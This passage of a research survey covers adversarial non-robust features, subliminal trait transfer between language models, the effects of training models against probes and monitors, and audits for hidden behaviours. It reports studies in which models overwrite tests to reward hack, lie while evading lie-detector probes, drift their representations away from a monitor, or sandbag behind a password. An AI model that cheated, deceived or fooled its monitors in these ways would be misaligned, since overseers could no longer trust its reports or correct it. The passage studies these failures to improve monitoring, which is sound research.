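where the minimum is over the alterations *δ* that an adversary may make, usually ones too small for people to notice. A useful feature that fails the robustness condition is a non-robust feature. If the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, its robust usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus the largest shift the adversary can cause, as Goh (2019) shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A feature with a usefulness of 0.5 that an adversary can shift by 0.8 therefore has a robust usefulness of −0.3.

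Tiny changes to an image can shift a feature a lot because the feature can add up many pixels. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose these numbers lie between 0 and 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a feature adds half of them and subtracts the other half in no visible pattern. Raising each added number by 0.01 and lowering each subtracted number by 0.01 looks like faint noise, but it shifts the feature by 2.2 standard deviations.

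Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal images.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent each class to one other class.
3. They altered the image imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to the new class.
4. They gave the altered image the new class as its label, so a picture that people would call a dog might have the label "cat".
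5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new classes by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gets 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it makes the visible content misleading. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will call normal dogs cats. The network's correct answers must therefore have come mostly from patterns in the alterations that also occur in normal images.

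Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, which is a network trained on altered images to resist such alterations. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images resisted these alterations fairly well, so a network's vulnerability depends partly on its training data.

They then analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly, with two normally distributed classes that have opposite means, *μ* and −*μ*, and the same covariance matrix *Σ*. The most accurate classifier labels an input *x* by the sign of *x*·*Σ*⁻¹*μ*, which is also the formula for the best linear probe. This classifier gives a large weight to any direction in which the data hardly vary, but an adversary can make a small change in that direction as easily as in any other.

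For example, suppose an image has only two numbers. Their means are 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other, and they vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and gets 98.7% of images right. If an adversary moves the second number by 0.2 towards the wrong class, accuracy falls to 9%. A classifier that uses only the first number starts at 84%, and moving that number by 0.2 reduces its accuracy only to 79%. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the low-variance directions were noisier than they are, which lowers accuracy on normal images in this example.

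"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) concludes that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A better explanation method would not solve this, because the problem comes from what the model has learned.

### Replies and rival explanations

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Goh tested whether the alterations contained faint traces of features people do see. The test used a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. After training on the images with random new classes, it got 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images right, so part of the random-class result came from leakage. After training on the fixed-rule images, it got only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is the stronger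 evidence.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Ordinary alterations that fooled one network also fooled a newly trained one 52.1% of the time. He constructed alterations that fooled the original network almost as reliably but fooled the new one only 0.8% of the time. A network trained on these images got 2.5% of normal images right, compared with 23.7% when he repeated the original experiment with ordinary alterations. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network, while others exploit patterns that many networks learn. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that the network had learned nothing from the alterations that failed to transfer, as their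 account predicts.

Goh also found a weakness in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, although it contains no hidden signal. Such mixtures can't explain the result of the fixed-rule experiment, because an alteration would flip only the useless part. The new network would then learn to link the useful part with the wrong class and fail on normal images.

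In another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that were all labelled incorrectly, and it still generalised to normal test images. Engstrom and colleagues explained how this could happen. A moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A second model trained on such labels learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. The second model can therefore learn what the first had learned from the first model's mistakes, even when every label looks wrong to a person.

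Later work has questioned how much these features have to do with the content of images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared training on labels with three methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in missing patches. On CIFAR-10, under every method, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on the original images. With non-robust features, the lowest figure was 31%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. However, they had extracted the features from classifiers trained on labels, so the features unsurprisingly suited that kind of training best.

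Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, which makes features overlap. Suppose 1,000 features each have a cosine of 1/64 with the direction for "cat", and an input changes each of them by 0.05. If the changes have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.025 along "cat". If an adversary chooses every sign, they add up to 0.78, which is a strong "cat" signal made from small changes to features that may have nothing to do with cats.

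*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but it did not confidently extend this finding to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training also reduced superposition in small networks. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained SAEs on it. The SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately in adversarially trained versions, and in the last part of the network, strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as normal images. They acknowledge that better reconstruction is only indirect evidence of less superposition.

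Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner test. In a toy task, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked and closely matched the ones they had calculated from the overlaps between directions. In CIFAR-10 image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten dimensions (0.16). They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

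Whether these patterns lie beyond human concepts depends on which explanation is right. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier uses real patterns in photographs that people can't perceive. If superposition is the main cause, the noise-like alteration may consist of many small changes to features that people could name individually, and a good enough dictionary could reveal those features. Both explanations could be right, because a network can also store a useful but imperceptible pattern in superposition.

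### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Text consists of discrete tokens, so changes to a sentence are easier to see than small changes to a photograph. But a language model often has several reasonable ways to continue a text, and its choices among them can carry information that readers miss. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this information can change another model's character, an effect they called subliminal learning.

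Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name owls when asked about its favourite animal. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning instead of numbers. They found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

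Subliminal learning differs in this respect from the image experiments, where networks with different architectures could learn from one another's adversarial examples. Non-robust features are at least partly in the photographs, but the owl signal seems to depend on the internal details of one model.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have predicted different next tokens. Excluding these tokens from training mostly removes the effect.

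Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers could teach a preference for owls or cats. Their idea is that the teacher's instruction acts like a steering vector, and that the student learns this vector during fine-tuning. They define the two vectors as

*v*<sub>teacher</sub> = mean of [*h*(trait instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)],

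*v*<sub>student</sub> = mean of [*h*′(neutral instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)],

where *x* is a training prompt, *h* is the original model's activation and *h*′ is the fine-tuned student's. Their similarity measure is the cosine between these vectors, averaged over all layers. It rose steadily during training. As a control, they trained students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, and the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

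They also intervened on both models:

- Adding *v*<sub>student</sub> to the original model gave it the trait without any fine-tuning.
- Resetting the student's component along *v*<sub>student</sub> to the original model's value removed more than half of the trait behaviour.
- When they removed *v*<sub>teacher</sub> from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students learned almost nothing of the trait.
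- When they steered a teacher with *v*<sub>teacher</sub> and gave it no trait instruction, students still learned the trait.

A simplified calculation shows how training on meaningless numbers can transmit a trait. Suppose the teacher is the original model with an owl vector *v* added to its last-layer activation, and the original model gives 7 and 4 equal probability as the next number. Number tokens have their own vectors, *g*("7") and *g*("4"), which are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to *v*. If *v*·(*g*("7") − *g*("4")) is 0.2, the teacher picks 7 over 4 about 55% of the time. Training the student to imitate the teacher pushes the student's activation along *g*("7") − *g*("4"), which points slightly towards *v*. Over thousands of tokens, the parts of these pushes unrelated to *v* mostly cancel, but the small parts along *v* add up. In a different model, the same numbers would push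 the activation in some other direction, which may have nothing to do with owls.

Blank and colleagues found such a small, consistent component in the gradients of their language models. They also predicted which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, the more *v*<sub>teacher</sub> increased the original model's preference for an animal, the more strongly students learned that preference (a correlation of 0.75). Steering failed for four animals, including rabbits and frogs, and students did not learn those preferences. Students also learned random vectors, but without acquiring any recognisable trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits similar to the teacher's.

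The explanation is incomplete, and the effect may be narrower than early results suggested. Steering with *v*<sub>student</sub> didn't fully reproduce the trait in Qwen, and the results were weaker after ten passes through the training data than after two. Students showed the effect when the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, but it disappeared in all three models tested when the researchers updated all the weights freely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, another 2026 paper, points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results can't show which methods produce the effect.

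*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass even between models with different base models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. It also describes a method that selects existing examples a biased teacher agrees with, so the teacher doesn't need to write the data.

### Can people learn a model's concepts?

If a model has concepts that people lack, researchers may be able to teach them to people. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its activations and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn. After four grandmasters studied positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, they did better on new positions of the same kind.

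The study is small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Chess also makes the task easier, because a much stronger program can check whether a player has found the right move. An auditor who learned an unfamiliar concept from a language model would usually have no such check.

In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining words for what models know. They added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained only those words' vectors, so that using one of the words in a prompt produced a certain kind of answer. One word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied. These experiments show that researchers can give a model a new word with a precise effect, but people already had concepts for length and variety. Teaching people an unfamiliar concept from a language model would be a harder test.

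### What an audit by named concepts can miss

A harmfulness probe can detect only what someone thought to label, and researchers don't know how much language models rely on concepts that nobody has named. The experiments that isolated imperceptible features and then trained networks on them used images. In language models, dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained, but that part could be unfamiliar concepts, familiar ones that the dictionary missed, or noise. People write most of the text that language models learn from, so we might expect the models' features to overlap more with human concepts than an image classifier's do. But models could still use statistical patterns in text that no writer intended and no reader notices.

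Language models provide more direct evidence that feature labels can mislead, since labels for random networks often score as well as those for trained ones. Subliminal learning adds another problem, because an entry active only on texts about owls could have an accurate label, yet adding its direction would also change how likely the model is to output one number rather than another. A label based on activating texts describes when the entry is active but omits most of its effect on the output. Such side effects probably matter little in one conversation, but they can matter when a company trains one model on another's output.

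The evidence is strongest that filtering data by meaning can fail, because researchers have shown this directly in language models. Subliminal learning usually requires the two models to share a base model, which may be the case when a company trains its next assistant on text from the current one. Filters for harmful words would not catch a signal in number sequences. But most of the controlled experiments used LoRA on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and simple traits such as a favourite animal, so they don't establish how often traits spread this way when a developer trains a frontier model on a large mixture of data.

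Companies could reduce the risk by generating training data with a model from a different base, although traits can sometimes transfer between such models too. They could also look for the trait in the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies learned traits without the training data, by comparing the trained model's weight changes with directions for words in the base model. This method can find only traits that have words.

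If the steering-vector account is right, auditors could check for a learned trait without naming it in advance. They could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same neutral prompts, average the difference in activations, and steer the original model with the result. If it then praised owls or recommended fraud, they would have found a change that no filter on the data had caught. Blank and colleagues' interventions suggest that this would reveal much of a single trait learned from narrow data. But ordinary training changes many things at once, so the average difference could mix them together and hide the one that matters.

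## What happens when training pushes against a tool?

Ordinary fine-tuning can rotate a harmfulness direction by 30 degrees and still leave an old probe working. The rotation is a side effect, because nothing in that training depends on the probe's output. But if a probe can recognise harmful or flattering answers, a company may be tempted to use its score in training to discourage them. This puts optimization pressure on the probe, because training then favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that leave the model's behaviour the same.

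### How directly training can push

The pressure depends on how training uses the tool:

- Training can ignore the tool. Engineers apply the probe only after training, and the model gains nothing by changing what it reads.
- A reward can drop when the tool flags an answer. In reinforcement learning the model writes many answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model gets one number for each answer and no information about how the probe computed its part of that number.
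- The training loss can include the probe's score, and training can differentiate through the probe. The gradient then specifies how to change the activation to lower the score.

For a linear probe with score *w*·*x*, the gradient with respect to the activation *x* is *w*, so each training step pushes *x* along −*w*. In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests had mean (1, 0), harmless ones had mean (−1, 0), and the best probe was (1, −0.8). The shortest move that gives a typical harmful request the score of a typical harmless one ends at about (−0.22, 0.98). This moves the first number, the only one whose average differs between the classes, 61% of the way from its harmful mean to its harmless mean. The probe now scores the request as harmless, but a later layer that uses the first number could still treat it differently from a typical harmless request.

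In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguishes training through the reward from training through a differentiated loss, and adds two cases. Engineers can alter activations during training, as in preventative steering, or regularly retrain the probe as training continues. He worries most about regular retraining, because a model that has escaped a long series of probes may no longer represent the concept in a way any simple probe can read. If the model has escaped only one fixed probe, a new one may still be able to read the concept.

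### Why an accurate probe can stop working

A probe's accuracy describes the answers on which engineers tested it. Training against the probe changes which answers the model writes. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model by penalising the KL divergence from the original. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the best possible result of such training as

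*π*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*),

where *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful answers, and each flagged answer loses 3 points. Before training, the model writes 1 unflagged harmful answer for every 19 flagged ones. At the optimum, training multiplies these odds by exp(3/*β*). If *β* is 0.5, the odds become about 21 to 1, and the probe catches less than 5% of the harmful answers the model now writes, even though the probe and its accuracy on the old answers haven't changed. If *β* is 3, the odds rise only to about 1 to 7, and the probe still catches 88%. Real training stops short of the optimum and can reinforce only answers that the model tries, so the result also depends on how much the model explores.

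Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested these factors with a probe for lies. They built 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest, mostly for training Llama 3.1 8B. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. Missed lies scored highest to imitate cheap human labellers, who prefer a pleasant lie when they don't recognise it.

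If the probe caught each lie at random with probability *p*, a lie would be worth 2 − 3*p* on average, which is less than the truth when *p* exceeds one third. But if the probe always misses a particular kind of lie, that kind is always worth 2. In the experiments, some models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers and evaded the probe, but reinforcement learning produced honest models when the probe caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Preference training on a fixed set of answers, which gives the model much less chance to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

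These labels were simulated, and the starting model had already received honesty training. The result still shows that the same probe can help or hurt, depending on settings that developers control.

### Penalising cheating in a small model

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as its designers intended. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three environments where cheating arose without any prompting or preparatory training. The model could overwrite the tests that checked its code in the coding environment, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in the medical environment, and pad its text with invented facts in the biography environment. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

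Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in cheating. The researchers then penalized answers that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a probe trained on other kinds of deception, and another was a large language model judge. Most runs still ended in cheating. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

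The monitors' accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. The probe correctly classified 76% of a test set of coding answers, and the judge 86%. Wong and colleagues compared them with simulated monitors that took the correct label and flipped it at random. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy suppressed cheating and preserved coding ability at least as well as the real ones. Their mistakes followed no pattern, so the model could not learn a type of cheating that they consistently missed.

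The rewards determine how accurate such a monitor must be to discourage cheating. A correct solution or a successful cheat earned 3.5 points, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns about 1.25. In general, if the monitor is equally accurate on honest and cheating answers, honest attempts earn more on average when its accuracy exceeds 1 − *s*/2, where *s* is the chance of solving the problem. For *s* = 0.35, the threshold is about 83%. A monitor with 70% accuracy falls below that, so the fact that it matched the real monitors mainly suggests that the real monitors were weak.

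The same formula may explain why easier problems helped. The success rate before training was 20% on the standard problems, which would require a monitor with 90% accuracy. On the easiest set it was 49%, which would require only about 75%. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easy problems ended in cheating, and cheating began about 70 training steps later than on the standard problems. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay cheating.

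### When the activations change

A monitor's accuracy can fall because the model writes different answers or because it represents the same answers differently. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues measured representation drift, which for a set of answers *y* is

drift = mean of [*s*(*h*<sub>trained</sub>(*y*)) − *s*(*h*<sub>base</sub>(*y*))],

where *h* is a model's activations on the answer and *s* is the probe's score, between 0 and 1. A drift of −0.3 means that the trained model's activations score 0.3 lower than the original model's, although the text is identical.

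In the runs with a probe penalty, the models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had misclassified from the start. The activations drifted later, after cheating had become common. Training never differentiates the reward through the probe, so the reward does not directly push the model to represent a given text differently. The drift may have occurred because the same weights choose the words and produce the activations, so updates that favour low-scoring answers also shift the activations more generally.

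Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating answers from their first three coding runs without a monitor. The probe separated cheating from other answers with an AUC of 0.98. They then used it as a penalty in new runs. Some of these runs used the same three seeds, so the model got its training problems in the same order, and the others used seven different seeds.

| Probe used as the penalty | Average drift | 95% interval |
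|---|---|---|
| Trained on other kinds of deception | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Trained on cheating answers, same seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trained on cheating answers, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The specialised probe suppressed cheating with both old and new seeds. Its readings did not drift in the three runs with old seeds, but with new seeds they shifted as much as the general probe's. Repeating a large training run just to build a probe for it would cost too much for most developers.

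Drift without cheating is easy to miss because a run can look successful to an engineer who checks only the model's answers. In one run, Wong and colleagues set a general probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The model never cheated, but each false alarm still lowered the reward. By the end, almost nothing triggered the probe, and drift had reached about −0.2. On a separate set of answers from cheating models, the share that the probe caught had fallen from 89% to 48%.

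The damage was local. The penalty used a probe on layer 22 of 36. Of the probes on four other layers, the one at layer 18 drifted somewhat, the one at layer 9 did not, and those at layers 27 and 35 gave slightly higher scores. In this setting, a probe on a distant layer could have served as a check if it was not used in training.

Holding a monitor out of training doesn't always protect it. In three runs that penalised the model based on a judge's verdicts, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30–34%. Wong and colleagues think stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented these drops. Models trained specifically to evade activation monitors have defeated some designs but not others.

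### Design lessons

A penalty must be large enough to discourage cheating, but if it dominates the reward, the model mainly learns to lower the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measured this balance by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Runs with a higher ratio cheated less (a correlation of −0.65) but had somewhat more drift (−0.24, where negative values mean lower probe scores). When the penalty grew with the probe's score and counted double, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers.

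Engineers can instead drop flagged answers from training, so that they are neither rewarded nor punished. This method, called screening, eliminated drift for probes, but models still learned to cheat from answers that the probe missed. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful cheat but kept answers in which the model tried to cheat and failed, or cheated and also solved the problem, and these were enough for the model to learn to cheat.

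For the medical and biography environments, Wong and colleagues combined these lessons. They lowered the threshold so that the monitors flagged more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and used the probes to screen answers rather than penalise them. The table shows the percentage-point change in cheating relative to training with no monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
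|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical | Judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography | Probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biography | Judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

In three of the four cases, this brought cheating down to about the level of the model before training or of a model trained without the loophole. The exception was the biography probe, which caught 68% of cheating answers in the data used to check it but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Screening and easier problems, which had helped elsewhere, made its results slightly worse. It is therefore better to test these lessons in each new case than to assume they hold.

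### Internal signals as rewards

Engineers can also use a probe to encourage a behaviour. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce fabrication in Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and flags those that are probably false. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. These scores are the main part of the reward. The model also has to stay legible and on topic, as judged by its original version.

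The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the new model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for generating useful training tasks, does the same. It explains that the reward then depends only on the text, so the model can't raise it by shifting its own activations. The model can still find text that the probe scores wrongly. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model's activations, and some of their models learned to lie anyway.

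The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 points of this reduction to the trained model fabricating less, 35 to the effect of inserting corrections while the model was still writing, and 13 to the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made about 31% fewer false claims. So about half of the total reduction came from training and from choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

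Prasad and colleagues checked in several ways whether the model had learned to please the probes instead:

- When they ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes selected successful corrections about as often as when they ran on the frozen copy's activations. This check used one seed.
- The model had not become vaguer to avoid mistakes. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.
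- Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, with the largest drop being 2 points on MMLU.
- In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

The same Gemini model also labeled the probes' training data, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could raise both the reward and the measured improvement. The researchers audited its labels by hand to reduce this risk. They conclude that the model being trained found it easier to correct claims than to fool the probes, but acknowledge that more training could change this.

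Bhalla and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Features as Rewards*, used internal signals to stop a model from learning unwanted habits. Their training data consisted of pairs of answers labelled as preferred or rejected. They subtracted a concept's score from the reward,

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λs*(*x*, *y*),

where *s* is the score from a probe, an SAE feature or a steering vector and *λ* sets the strength. If the preferred answers happen to contain more bold text, this removes the model's incentive to use more of it. Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead.

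The result was checked without relying on the signal itself, by using a text search to count bold text, tables, emoji and similar formatting in the answers. The method reduced the targeted formatting but usually reduced other kinds too, because a linear probe for bold text responded more to elaborate style in general than to bold text specifically. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the formatting.

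They also found that ordinary training on this public dataset made models refuse fewer harmful requests. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, rewarding refusal through an internal signal was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Steering with the refusal vector from before training still worked on these models. It worked less well on models whose training had involved adding that vector to the preferred answers, and recomputing the vector only partly solved the problem.

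Results were weaker for habits that overlap with others. The researchers targeted four such habits, including flattery in answers about physics. Their best method reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant.

### Holding a direction in place

Some methods use a direction during training to protect it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes a method for keeping an assistant's refusals intact while engineers fine-tune it on new tasks. The refusal direction shifts especially sharply in the first pass through the data, so the method adds a penalty to the usual loss,

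*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + *α*‖*z*<sub>t</sub> − *z*₀‖,

where *z*₀ contains the training examples' components along the refusal direction at the start and *z*<sub>t</sub> contains them at step *t*. With *α* at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty usually reduced both the shift and the loss of safety without making the model worse at the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning data consists mostly of harmless requests, which lie on one side of the direction, so the penalty works better with a broader range of examples.

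Other defences described in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) freeze the layers most important for safety, mix safety examples into the training data, or restrict weight updates that would affect safety. The paper's own method constrains both weights and activations.

The anchoring method also differentiates through the refusal direction during training, but its penalty is lowest when the model's components along that direction stay the same, so evading detection doesn't reduce the penalty. Because the penalty constrains only those components, later layers could still come to respond to the direction differently. A company using such a method would therefore still have to test whether its assistant refuses harmful requests.

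### Small models and frontier training

The evidence of drift under a penalty comes from one 4-billion-parameter model trained on tasks with a known loophole. Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways under such pressure and that probes for them may be harder to train. The evidence that internal rewards work is also limited. Prasad and colleagues trained one 12-billion-parameter model for 360 steps, and Bhalla and colleagues used preference data with fixed answers, which left little room for exploration.

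Much less is public about frontier training, where developers run reinforcement learning at far larger scale on many tasks at once. Wong and colleagues cite related OpenAI research, which found that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning could fail to stop the cheating and make the reasoning less revealing. This is a reason for caution about monitors in general, but it doesn't show how activations would change.

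In February 2026 Nanda said he would be very surprised if frontier developers used model internals in training soon, because it would complicate highly optimised software. A commenter replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take at most a few days of work. Nanda also noted that developers have long used reward models that end in a linear layer, which is basically a probe on the last activation. This doesn't seem to have badly harmed interpretability, although training with a probe for deception in a middle layer might have a different effect.

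Critics of using a model's internals in training want to keep interpretability as a held-out test. Once a company has trained against its lie detector, a low reading could mean either that the assistant is honest or that the detector has stopped working. Nanda accepts that this is the strongest objection, but argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour and that whether internals are more fragile is an empirical question. He also points out that training usually finds the easiest solution, so a probe doesn't have to withstand every attack if behaving well is easier than defeating it. His critics answer that companies will adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

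The drift that occurred without cheating supports the critics' concern, because the penalty damaged the probe in a run whose outputs looked fine. But the test in that run used the old probe. A new probe trained on the same model might have worked, and Nanda lists this as an open question.

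## What have audits built on these regularities found and missed?

Training a model against a tool can ruin the tool, but most audits so far have used tools that nobody had trained against. Researchers usually test these tools by hiding a problem in a model and asking other people or another AI to find it.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and trained it not to reveal this. They asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to work out what was wrong. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. Audits like this are hard to use for comparing tools because people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer.

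In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, set auditors a harder problem. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. One team fine-tuned five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors.

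The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging models, so they judged only one of the five correctly. The probes correctly pointed to a sandbagging model on many tests, which made them more useful than reading transcripts. But the models' odd habits also set off false alarms, and the auditors had no good way to tell which readings to trust.

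In a second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly. Developers may therefore find this kind of underperformance easier to remove than to detect. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so their promising results don't show that SAEs would have helped the auditors.

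Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

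With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the model. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the tool that made the model continue raw text, 53.2% with the one that made it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that made it continue a reply that the prompt had started.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups trained more strongly against confession, they did 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. These differences are only slightly larger than the sampling error of about 3 points in each group's chat-only rate, which comes from 224 runs. Steering models towards honesty had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate to 22.3% overall. The steered models often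 admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

SAEs made a large difference in one case, where some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because the active entries concerned AI governance and criticism of governments. But it found the scepticism in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and didn't find the cheating.

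So a white-box tool can return the right evidence without improving the audit. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might have recognised what the contest entries meant. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of interface to matter less as agents become more capable.

### Probes for lies

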